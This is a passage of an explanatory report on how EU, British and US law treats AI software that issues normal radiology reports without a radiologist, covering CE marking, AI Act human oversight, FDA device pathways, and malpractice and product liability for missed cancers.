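According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*, Oxipit said ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 radiographs at pilot sites with no clinically relevant errors. No peer-reviewed study of the product had yet appeared. The rates found in the later British comparison with written reports imply about 90 clinically significant misses in 500,000 radiographs. The pilot sites may have used a stricter threshold or had healthier patients, but their staff may also have overlooked some errors.

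Vara says that at least one radiologist will read every examination the AI does not clear. In the Spanish AITIC trial, two radiologists read each such examination, so the trial's results may not apply to a programme that uses only one.

Vara is certified for both ordinary mammography and tomosynthesis, but its announcement does not specify whether reporting without a radiologist covers both. This could matter because most of the cancers the AI cleared in AITIC were in tomosynthesis examinations.

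The Next Web noted that Vara had not named its notified body, but buyers can identify it from the number that must appear with the CE mark. It is harder to find out what evidence the body reviewed. PRAIM, the main study Vara cites, did not test reporting without a radiologist, and MedTech Dive reports that Vara funded the study. The notified body may also have seen unpublished data on clearing scans without a radiologist, but other researchers cannot assess that data.

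No third radiology product appears to be certified to issue final reports on normal scans without a human reader. Outside radiology, a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images received a CE mark in 2013, before ChestLink, according to The Verge Today. Oxipit's claim that ChestLink was the first autonomous product in medical imaging is therefore doubtful unless it is limited to radiology.

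### National rules on who must read the images

A CE mark allows a company to sell a product, but it does not require anyone to use it and does not override national rules on how doctors work. Vara acknowledges that introducing AI reporting without a radiologist will depend on national guidelines, which do not yet permit it for some of its customers.

Vara says that more than half of Germany's organised screening programme uses its software. Each woman's scan in the programme gets two independent readings, so the programme would have to change its rules before scans cleared by the AI could go unread. The European guidelines' preference for double reading does not bind national programmes.

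Hospitals and clinics in different countries use ChestLink differently under the same certificate. The Dutch hospital in Leiden believes the law requires a doctor to validate every result, while patients at the Lithuanian clinic in Kaunas do not wait for a radiologist.

Radiation protection law may be a barrier throughout the EU. Directive 2013/59/Euratom makes a practitioner, such as a doctor, clinically responsible for each medical use of X-rays. Hardian Health points out that this responsibility includes clinically evaluating the outcome, which in radiology means interpreting the image. It concludes that the responsibility must lie with a suitably trained person.

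That does not necessarily mean the person must look at every image. A radiologist might approve the conditions under which AI clears scans and remain responsible for the results, much as a laboratory director is responsible for automated blood tests. But a national authority could reasonably object that nobody has evaluated an image that only software has analysed. Each country has to write the directive into its own laws, so the answer may vary.

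Oxipit also had to register with Britain's own device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, to sell ChestLink there. Britain's radiation rules, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, treat the evaluation of an image as part of the procedure, and Hardian Health interprets them as allowing only a registered health professional to do it. The Royal College of Radiologists' standards also called for a person to check AI output at the time of the analysis. These standards can change more easily than legislation, but a hospital that ignored them would struggle to defend itself after a missed cancer.

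### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds separate requirements for high-risk AI systems. AI that is itself a medical device is high-risk if a notified body must assess it, so ChestLink and Vara are both high-risk. This status does not raise their class under the Medical Device Regulation, as the Medical Device Coordination Group (2025) explains.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. This oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A hospital that uses the system would also have to ensure that its staff carry out the oversight, according to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*.

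*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties for medical devices to 2 August 2028, partly because technical standards were late. AI for sorting emergency patients is on a separate list of high-risk uses, to which the duties apply from 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, draft Commission guidelines would apply both sets of rules to medical devices that sort emergency patients. This is unlikely to affect Vara's product, because it sorts screening examinations, not emergency patients.

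Products already on the market may avoid Article 14 for longer. The 2026 regulation exempts systems first sold before the relevant date, but a significant design change ends the exemption, and AI companies update their products often. The exemption covers later copies of the same model, so a hospital could install an unchanged version of ChestLink after August 2028 without the new rules applying. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include those used in state screening programmes, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

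Vara argues that ATMON, its monitoring system, provides the oversight the Act requires. The argument relies on the difference between a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, and a person "on the loop", who supervises the system and can intervene. Article 14 gives this argument some support, because it explicitly requires two people to verify each match made by certain biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance, but contains no such requirement for medical images.

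The opposing argument is that people must be able to reverse an individual output, and nobody can correct a false normal report without knowing it is wrong. Monitoring detects changes across many examinations, sometimes only after years, and may never identify the women affected. Article 14 also requires human oversight, so an automatic return to full reading is not enough. Someone must receive ATMON's warnings and have the authority to act on them.

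Monitoring could probably satisfy Article 14 if a named radiologist were responsible for it, could stop the system, and could review any examination the system had cleared when a woman or her doctor had concerns. A dashboard that nobody regularly checked would be much harder to defend. No court appears to have ruled on this, and the Commission has not yet decided how far Article 14 will apply to medical devices. By August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements can be relaxed where device law already provides equivalent protection, and it may consider relaxing the human oversight requirement.

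In December 2025, the Commission proposed making the AI Act largely inapplicable to medical devices. Parliament and the Council rejected this in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, but another firm, Taylor Wessing, expects the debate to continue in the negotiations on the Medical Device Regulation.

### Solely automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When such a decision uses health data, the patient must give explicit consent, or a law must permit it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require safeguards for the patient, which Hardian Health expects would include a simple way to ask for human intervention or challenge the result.

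In screening, a normal report from AI would probably count as an automated decision, because it determines that the woman is not recalled and no person reviews it. The effect can be significant, because a false normal result can delay treatment for cancer. Even if correct normal results have no significant effect, the programme cannot tell at the time which results are false.

It is less clear whether an AI report on a chest radiograph counts as an automated decision, because the treating doctor still decides what to do next. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A doctor who sends a patient home mainly because of an AI report may be relying on it just as heavily.

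A screening programme could ask for consent when it invites women and have radiologists read the mammograms of those who refuse. If one woman in ten refused, a system that would otherwise clear 60% of examinations would clear about 54%, so most of the reduction in radiologists' work would remain. A law authorising AI to report without a radiologist would avoid the need for individual consent but would have to include safeguards for patients.

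The 2026 changes to the AI Act leave these data protection rules in place. A separate EU package on data and cybersecurity is still under negotiation, and the law firm Freshfields expects agreement in the first half of 2027.

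## The position in the United States

As of December 2026, no company appears to have permission to sell software in the United States that issues final normal reports on chest radiographs or mammograms that no radiologist has read. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology, but it classifies them on the assumption that a clinician still reads the image. Reporting without a radiologist would need a new category and, for mammograms, almost certainly a change in federal law.

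### How the FDA sorts imaging AI

The FDA sorts most software used to look for disease in medical images into four types, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

| Type | What the software does | What the clinician still does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection aid | Marks areas that may be abnormal | Interprets the image |
| Diagnosis aid | Assesses a finding, for example how likely it is to be cancer | Makes the diagnosis and decides on treatment |
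| Detection and diagnosis aid | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Triage tool | Moves urgent or suspicious images up the worklist | Reads every image |

More advanced technology does not change a product's type. In September 2026, DeepHealth announced that the FDA had cleared a chest X-ray product that uses a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks). The FDA cleared it only as a detection aid, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

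The testing requirements are also written for software that assists a reader. The federal regulation on diagnosis aids, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, requires manufacturers to report how the software performs alone and to show that it improves readers' performance. CheXpert outperformed most radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment described earlier but did not make them more accurate on average, so a similar product could fail the second requirement.

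"Triage" has two meanings in FDA documents. The triage tools in the table only change the order in which radiologists read images. Under the regulation for this type of tool, the software may not remove cases from the reading queue. Lunit's chest X-ray triage product, for example, is not for stand-alone use in clinical decisions, according to a summary by the consulting firm Innolitics.

The FDA's guidance document *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) uses the term "computer-triage devices" for software that reduces or eliminates part of a clinician's work. Its example is a program that identifies normal magnetic resonance scans so that no clinician has to review them. This is automatic reporting of normal scans, but the guidance does not cover it and only advises manufacturers to contact the agency.

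### The 510(k) and De Novo routes

American law sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, class II devices must also meet special controls for their type, and class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. A new type of device starts in class III, as FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) explains.

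Most radiology AI avoids class III through a 510(k) submission, which must show that the product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a product already on the market. The new product must have the same intended use as the predicate and be as safe and effective, without raising different safety questions. Carey reported that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025. Software that declares scans normal without a radiologist could not easily use this route, because the existing products all leave the reading to a clinician.

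The first such product would probably need a De Novo request, which is for new types of device with risks that general and special controls can manage. If the FDA granted it, the product would go into class II, and later companies could use it as a predicate for 510(k) submissions. If the FDA decided that special controls could not make missed cancers rare enough, the company would need premarket approval.

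A De Novo authorisation can still come with tight limits. In 2026, the FDA authorised software that helps distinguish Parkinson's disease from similar conditions on brain scans, but only as a supplement to a neurological assessment and other tests, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*.

New types of device can take years to appear in the published regulations. PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* describes an order for a type of image-measuring software that took effect in June 2026, more than three years after the FDA classified that type in February 2023. The lack of a published category for reports that no radiologist has read therefore does not prove that the FDA has authorized no such software, but manufacturers' statements also suggest that it has not. ScreenPoint, which makes the Transpara system used in the Spanish AITIC trial, wrote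 in April 2026 that the FDA had not cleared the practice of leaving low-risk mammograms unread (ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* (2026)).

The FDA has not published a standard of evidence for software that reports scans as normal without a radiologist reading them. In its guidance on detection aids, it asks for tests of the software alone, on patients like those the software is meant for, with a reference standard fixed beforehand. A company would presumably also have to test the software at the exact threshold it planned to use in the product, follow cleared patients for missed disease, and show that the results hold for different scanners. Testing whether the software improves radiologists' performance would make no sense, because no radiologist would read the cleared scans.

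### The precedent from eye disease

The FDA has already authorised autonomous diagnosis outside radiology. In April 2018, it granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software reports whether there is more than mild disease, without a clinician having to interpret the photographs. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and those with a negative result return for another test in 12 months.

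The company tested IDx-DR prospectively on adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites, after setting targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Among the 819 people in the main analysis, it detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%). The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was about 82% to 91%, so the true figure could be slightly below the target.

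IDx-DR missed about one case in eight, which amounted to 43 missed cases per 1,000 people it cleared. In AITIC, the comparable figure was about 0.55 known cancers per 1,000 cleared examinations. The FDA could accept the higher figure partly because many people with diabetes do not have regular eye examinations, so the alternative to the software was often no test. Humans already read every mammogram and nearly every chest radiograph, so AI that clears them alone removes a check that patients now receive.

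The eye test also has a much narrower task. IDx-DR checks for one disease in people known to have diabetes, while a normal chest radiograph report implies that dozens of possible abnormalities are absent. Mammography is closer to the precedent because the reader looks mainly for cancer.

But cancer is much rarer among screened women than retinopathy was in the IDx-DR trial, where 24% of participants had it. At 6.5 cancers per 1,000 women, a trial would need about 30,000 women, 37 times as many people as in the IDx-DR analysis, to include 198 with cancer. AITIC shows that a trial of this size is possible.

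A mammography trial would still have a weaker reference standard than the IDx-DR trial, because it cannot check every woman as thoroughly. In the IDx-DR trial, specialists graded more detailed images of every participant's eyes, whatever the software had found.

One De Novo decision can make it easier for other companies to get similar products cleared. After the FDA authorised IDx-DR through that route, it cleared a competing system, EyeArt, through a 510(k) submission in 2020. A first authorisation for AI that reports normal chest radiographs on its own could have the same effect, so the evidence the FDA required for it would influence every later product.

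### Proposals to change the rules

Revised guidance in January 2026 kept software that analyses medical images to make diagnostic recommendations under FDA oversight, according to the American College of Radiology (ACR). A company therefore cannot avoid FDA review by calling such software decision support.

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, formerly Annalise.ai, petitioned to loosen the rules for the four types in the table. The change would have let a manufacturer with a 510(k) clearance sell further products of the same kind without a new review, if it met conditions such as monitoring them after sale. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, the company argued that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, while AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks.

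The FDA received more than 45 comments and denied the petition on 1 April 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Most of the comments opposed it. RSNA objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products, not just small changes to existing ones.

Past submissions gave the FDA a strong reason to refuse. Carey reported that, over several years, the FDA had put on hold every submission it eventually cleared under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. It did so each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results, and many of the manufacturers had previous authorisations.

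The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a product's performance changed. The FDA replied that, without a biopsy, a doctor often cannot tell whether the AI is right about a suspicious area on a mammogram. Errors on scans that nobody reads would be even harder to notice. But if radiologists catch few of the AI's errors, patients lose less protection when no radiologist reads the scan.

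Approval of the petition would not have allowed AI to report scans that no clinician had read, because all four types leave the reading to a clinician. The FDA came closer to the subject in August 2026, with a discussion paper on generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the discussion paper's two scales of risk. One runs from software that only informs a clinician to fully autonomous software, and the other measures how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. An autonomous report that wrongly called a cancer patient's scan normal would be near the top of both.

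The paper suggests evaluating such software somewhat as doctors are evaluated, with tests of knowledge followed by supervised practice and periodic reassessment. Evidence could come from prospective studies or silent trials, such as the British trial of Harrison.ai's system. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before software is sold if it is monitored more closely afterwards, though Lenz writes that the agency has been reluctant to do this in the past.

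These ideas are at an early stage. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not guidance and does not propose any change in policy. It also leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to adopt them. Some lawyers doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The paper would not apply directly to systems that only score images. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that the agency plans to finalise its guidance on AI devices and draft separate guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

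Two related bills in Congress would not remove the legal requirement for a physician to interpret mammograms. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 proposed letting AI prescribe drugs if a state and the FDA had authorised it, and the Health Tech Investment Act proposed more reliable Medicare payment for services that use AI.

### First Read and the breakthrough designation

In June 2026, the company Aidoc announced that the FDA had granted a breakthrough designation to First Read, which drafts preliminary reports on chest radiographs. The drafts would cover more than 100 findings, according to Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*.

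The designation gives a company more contact with the FDA during development and priority when the agency reviews its application. To qualify, a device must offer the prospect of better treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition and meet at least one further criterion, such as using breakthrough technology. The designation does not clear First Read for sale, and Aidoc must still prove that the device is safe and effective.

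Harrison.ai also received the FDA's breakthrough device designation for its report-drafting software in November. Only 16% of devices with the designation have been authorized for sale, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The figure is low partly because many of the devices are still in development.

Harrison.ai says a radiologist will review, edit and approve every report. Aidoc presents First Read as a way to save radiologists time, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). In Harrison.ai's pilot study, radiologists finished reports in about half the time when they had a draft. A radiologist who only glanced at normal drafts before approving them would catch few of the AI's errors, but the law would still treat the reports as the radiologist's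 own.

### Barriers outside the FDA's device rules

The clearest barrier to AI interpreting mammograms alone is the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, which requires a qualified physician to interpret them. The FDA's regulations for the Act require the physician to have a medical licence and specific training, and to interpret at least 960 mammographic examinations every two years to stay qualified. Each report must name the interpreting physician. The FDA can approve alternatives to some of its own quality standards, but the requirement for a physician is in the Act itself, so Congress would probably have to change it.

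No equivalent federal law covers chest radiographs. Hospitals that treat Medicare patients need a radiologist to interpret an image only if their medical staff decide it requires a radiologist's expertise. This allows another clinician to read some images, but it does not clearly allow a hospital to leave them unread.

State licensing laws are a further obstacle. Diagnosis generally counts as practising medicine, which requires a licence, and states license people, not software. FDA authorisation does not override these laws. Clinics have still been able to use IDx-DR, probably because a licensed clinician orders the test and acts on its result. The same reasoning could apply to a chest radiograph, but less easily to a screening mammogram, which a woman can often book without a doctor's order. Some states are also adding rules for AI. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 requires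 practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates.

Payment depends on a physician's interpretation too. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, pays one fee for taking an image and another for a physician's interpretation and written report. If AI alone reported a chest radiograph, nobody could claim the second fee under the usual billing codes. The Medicare statute defines screening mammography as including a physician's interpretation, so a mammogram read only by AI might not qualify for payment at all.

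Payment rules can change, as they did for IDx-DR. A billing code for autonomous analysis of retinal photographs took effect in 2021, and Medicare set a national rate for 2022, almost four years after the FDA's decision.

### Removing the only reader

In American clinics, one person reads each mammogram, so AI can replace one human reading per scan, whereas most European programmes have two. The table shows how many human readings 10,000 mammograms would need if AI could clear 60% of them.

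| Role of AI | Programme with two readers | Clinic with one reader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Replaces one reader | 10,000 | 0 |
| Clears 60%, and the usual number of radiologists read the rest | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Clears 60%, and two radiologists read each of the rest | 8,000 | 8,000 |

European programmes can therefore halve their readings and still have a human read every mammogram. In a clinic where only one person reads each mammogram, AI can reduce the number of readings only if no human reads some of them. Otherwise it can only make each reading faster, as ScreenPoint Medical acknowledges.

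In some ways, the case for having AI clear scans is stronger in the United States than in Europe. The AI only has to match one radiologist, not two. American radiologists also recall many more healthy women, so clearing scans could prevent more false alarms. Many American women are screened every year, which gives a missed cancer less time to grow before the next mammogram.

But AITIC's results may not carry over to the United States, because they depended on two radiologists reading the remaining mammograms with AI's help. An American clinic could do the same by using some of the saved time for a second reading, as in the last row of the table, and would still need 20% fewer readings than now.

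PRISM, the main American trial under way, is led by two University of California campuses. It is testing whether the AI tool Transpara helps radiologists find cancer more accurately and recall fewer healthy women. Radiologists will still read the mammograms, so the trial will not settle whether AI can read them alone.

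## Who is liable when no radiologist looked

No court appears to have ruled on a case in which AI cleared a scan without a radiologist, so lawyers must reason from the general rules on medical negligence and defective products, which differ between countries.

An invented case shows how those rules might apply. In February 2027, a 62-year-old smoker in an EU country sees her doctor about a persistent cough. The doctor orders a chest radiograph at a hospital that bought an autonomous AI system the month before. The system scores the image just below its threshold and reports it as normal, and the doctor sends her home. A year later she coughs up blood, and a CT scan shows lung cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. A radiologist rechecks the first radiograph and sees a small tumour partly hidden behind a rib.

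Apart from the AI, this kind of dispute is familiar. Most British claims that blame radiology allege a missed or delayed tumour diagnosis, according to *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*.

### What the patient must prove

A claim against a doctor or hospital is normally for negligence. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* explains that in Romania the patient must show harm, fault and a causal link between them. Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, so a manufacturer can be liable even if it took every reasonable care. *Beyond Automation* warns against treating negligence and product liability as one question, because different rules apply to defective products, badly run hospitals and careless doctors.

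| Possible defendant | What the patient must show, besides harm and a causal link | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The software was defective | Every system misses some tumours, and this one missed no more than its instructions stated |
| Hospital | It chose, set up or monitored the system carelessly | It tested the system on its own patients and followed the instructions |
| Radiologist who approved the system | A competent radiologist would not have approved it, or would have stopped using it | The published evidence supported its use |
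| Referring doctor | A competent doctor would have investigated the cough further, despite the normal report | Doctors ordinarily rely on such reports |

If a radiologist had read the image, the court would ask whether a competent colleague would have seen the tumour at the time. With no human reading to judge, the patient has to challenge earlier decisions that the hospital and its radiologist made about thousands of patients at once. Both may have acted carefully, so the claim could fail even though the software missed a tumour that most radiologists would have found. A court could avoid this by holding that a hospital owes every patient a reading as good as a competent radiologist's, whether a person or software does it.

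The referring doctor may be the easiest person to sue for negligence in this case, because the doctor knew about the smoking and the cough, information the software did not have. Screening programmes usually have no referring doctor.

The patient must also show that the delay changed her outcome. Suppose a diagnosis in 2027 would have given her a 60% chance of surviving five years, and she now has a 30% chance. She would probably have survived with the earlier diagnosis, which is enough for a court that asks what was more likely than not. If her chance had fallen from 40% to 20%, she would probably have died anyway, and the claim could fail. In Gregg v Scott (2005), the House of Lords rejected a claim by a man whose chance of surviving ten years had fallen from 42% to 25% after a doctor misdiagnosed his cancer. French courts and many American states do compensate patients for a lost chance.

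### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's 1985 rules on defective products leave it unclear whether software counts as a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes clear that it does. Its introductory text also says that developers of AI systems should count as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes. The directive applies to products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, so it would cover the system in the example. The 1985 rules still cover earlier products, probably including copies of ChestLink already in use.

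Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the instructions, the foreseeable use and, if the product's purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to prevent it. The patient would argue that software for ruling out disease fails its purpose when it clears a scan with a visible tumour. The manufacturer would reply that nobody can expect a system to find everything.

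Whether the manufacturer is liable for a missed abnormality depends on what courts count as a defect. In the British comparison of ChestLink with written reports, about 1.5 of every 1,000 cleared radiographs had a clinically significant miss. At that rate, a hospital that cleared 20,000 radiographs a year would have about 30 such misses. If courts treated every miss as evidence of a defect, the manufacturer could face 30 claims a year from that hospital's patients. If they considered the software defective only when its overall miss rate exceeded the stated rate, the 30 patients might have no claim. Courts could also ask whether a competent radiologist would have found the abnormality. This seems the fairest standard, since a radiologist would otherwise have read the scan, but the directive does not prescribe it.

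The directive does more to help patients with proof. A patient who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence, which might include the score the AI gave the image, the threshold and the results of earlier tests. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

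It may be impossible to explain why a neural network gave one image a low score, so the rule on complexity could matter a great deal. The rule helps the patient prove a defect, but it does not settle whether a single missed tumour counts as a defect.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It normally also has a defence if the defect arose after the sale, unless the defect was caused by an update under its control or by its failure to provide an update needed for safety. The manufacturer could therefore be liable for performance drift, for example if it knew that a new scanner lowered the software's scores and did not adjust the software. The hospital's carelessness would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. A hospital that substantially modified the software without the manufacturer's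 agreement could itself count as a manufacturer.

The patient has three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was responsible. Her right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### How far countries have adopted the rules

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many seem likely to be late. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve others had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The law firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany passed its law on 8 October. Austria had not sent a government bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Until a country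 writes the directive into law, patients there generally cannot rely on it against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

National laws will also differ somewhat. Finland will not let manufacturers argue that a defect was undiscoverable, whereas Germany generally will. According to Reed Smith, the Finnish and Swedish drafts require patients to face less than "excessive" difficulty, which could make it easier for them to benefit from the presumptions. The directive does not clearly allow this, so courts may have to decide.

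No similar EU law helps patients who sue a hospital or doctor for negligence over AI. The European Commission proposed one, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and presume a causal link in some cases, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025 after seeing "no foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025).

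Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law in October 2026, but centre-right members replied that the AI Act was enough, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). For now, EU law makes it easier to prove a case against the manufacturer than against the hospital. A patient whose complaint is that the hospital ignored a warning about drift must rely on national negligence law.

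### Malpractice and the missing intermediary in the United States

American doctors commit malpractice if they harm a patient by falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would do. Expert witnesses usually tell the jury what that standard is. Radiologists now read nearly every chest radiograph, so a hospital that let software read some alone would have trouble showing that it met the standard, even if the software was accurate. The standard could change as practice changes. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that doctors may one day be negligent for not using AI.

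A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence, but software is not an employee, so the patient would have to show that the hospital itself chose or supervised the software carelessly. Courts have said little about how thoroughly a hospital must check the devices it buys. In Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital, a New Mexico appeals court refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for defective jaw implants that a doctor had chosen. The court did not decide whether the hospital had a duty to investigate the implants' safety.

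Manufacturers have so far had considerable protection from liability. Courts have hesitated to apply product liability to healthcare software, partly because a doctor makes the final decision. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer also meets its duty to warn patients of a risk by adequately warning the doctor, who must then inform the patient. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* gives two reasons for this rule. A doctor can judge what a general warning means for a particular patient, and manufacturers once had no practical way to warn patients directly.

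The first reason mostly no longer applies when no radiologist reads the scan. The manufacturer might argue that the intermediary was the radiologist who approved the system, who could understand a warning about tumours hidden behind ribs. But that radiologist never saw this patient's image, and the referring doctor, who knew the patient, may not have known that software alone had read it. Neither could have used the warning as the doctrine assumes.

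*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) discusses chatbots that advise patients directly. It reports that courts have consistently held that manufacturers owe a duty to the patient when there is no intermediary, though what form that liability would take for AI developers is unsettled. Software that clears scans is a less extreme case, because a doctor still receives the report. Even so, Crowell & Moring's *Shifting Liability* warns manufacturers that they could lose the intermediary defence, or even be liable for malpractice, if their software picks out normal images for no further review.

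Without the doctrine, the patient would still need a legal basis for suing the manufacturer. In May 2025, a federal court accepted in Garcia v. Character Technologies that a chatbot can count as a product in design-defect claims. The case settled in January 2026 before any appeal, so it is a weak precedent, especially for a medical device.

FDA approval could also block a patient's claim against the manufacturer. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot bring state-law claims challenging the safety of a device that has premarket approval. In 1996 it had allowed such claims for a device cleared through the 510(k) route. It has not decided the question for De Novo authorisation, the most likely route for the first autonomous radiology product. If the FDA instead required premarket approval, patients would have stronger evidence that the software was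 safe, but those it harmed would have much less chance of suing the manufacturer.

### How jurors judge radiologists who use AI

American juries decide many of the malpractice claims that go to trial, so their attitude to AI affects what radiologists and hospitals do. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested public attitudes in a randomised experiment, published in NEJM AI in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public considered two invented lawsuits, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after delayed treatment.

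The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. The table shows four results for the brain bleed.

| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI had also missed the bleed | 50% |
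| The AI had also missed the bleed, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI had found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. Jurors may treat the AI's flag as proof that the bleed was easy to see, although AI and radiologists often miss different things. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is always right, which would explain why learning the AI's error rates made them more sympathetic to the radiologist.

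The error rate in the third row, the false omission rate, is 100% minus the negative predictive value, so it is just as misleading when disease is rare. A hospital defending an autonomous system would still have good reason to quote it to a jury.

In a follow-up experiment with the same brain bleed, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist dismissed the flag. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reported that 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had reviewed the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. AJMC (2026) notes that a second review might not reduce liability when the AI also missed the abnormality.

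These experiments cannot predict verdicts, because real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case, and many claims settle before trial. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that in many other countries, court-appointed experts decide liability instead of lay jurors. None of the fictional radiologists in the experiments had left a scan to AI alone, so the results do not show whether jurors would be harsher or more lenient towards a hospital that did.

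### Deference and nominal signatures

Still, the results give radiologists a reason to follow the AI when it flags something. A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag may face a lawsuit that is harder to defend than if there had been no AI. An unnecessary follow-up test is less likely to lead to a lawsuit. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), an earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults, also found an advantage in following AI. Participants saw doctors who accepted its advice to give standard treatment as less liable than those who rejected it. In screening, most of the AI's flags are false alarms, so following them to avoid lawsuits would mean recalling more healthy women.

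Liability also gives hospitals and manufacturers a reason to keep a radiologist's signature on reports that the radiologist has barely checked. The manufacturer can then say a doctor made the decision, and the hospital can say it kept to customary practice. A radiologist who signed 20,000 normal reports a year, at five seconds each, would spend about 28 hours on them. At the British miss rate, about 30 of those reports would contain a clinically significant miss, and the radiologist would be responsible for all of them but have little chance of noticing any.

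The signature might not protect the radiologist, since half of Bernstein's participants sided with the patient even when the AI had also missed the bleed. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

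### Proposals for compensating patients

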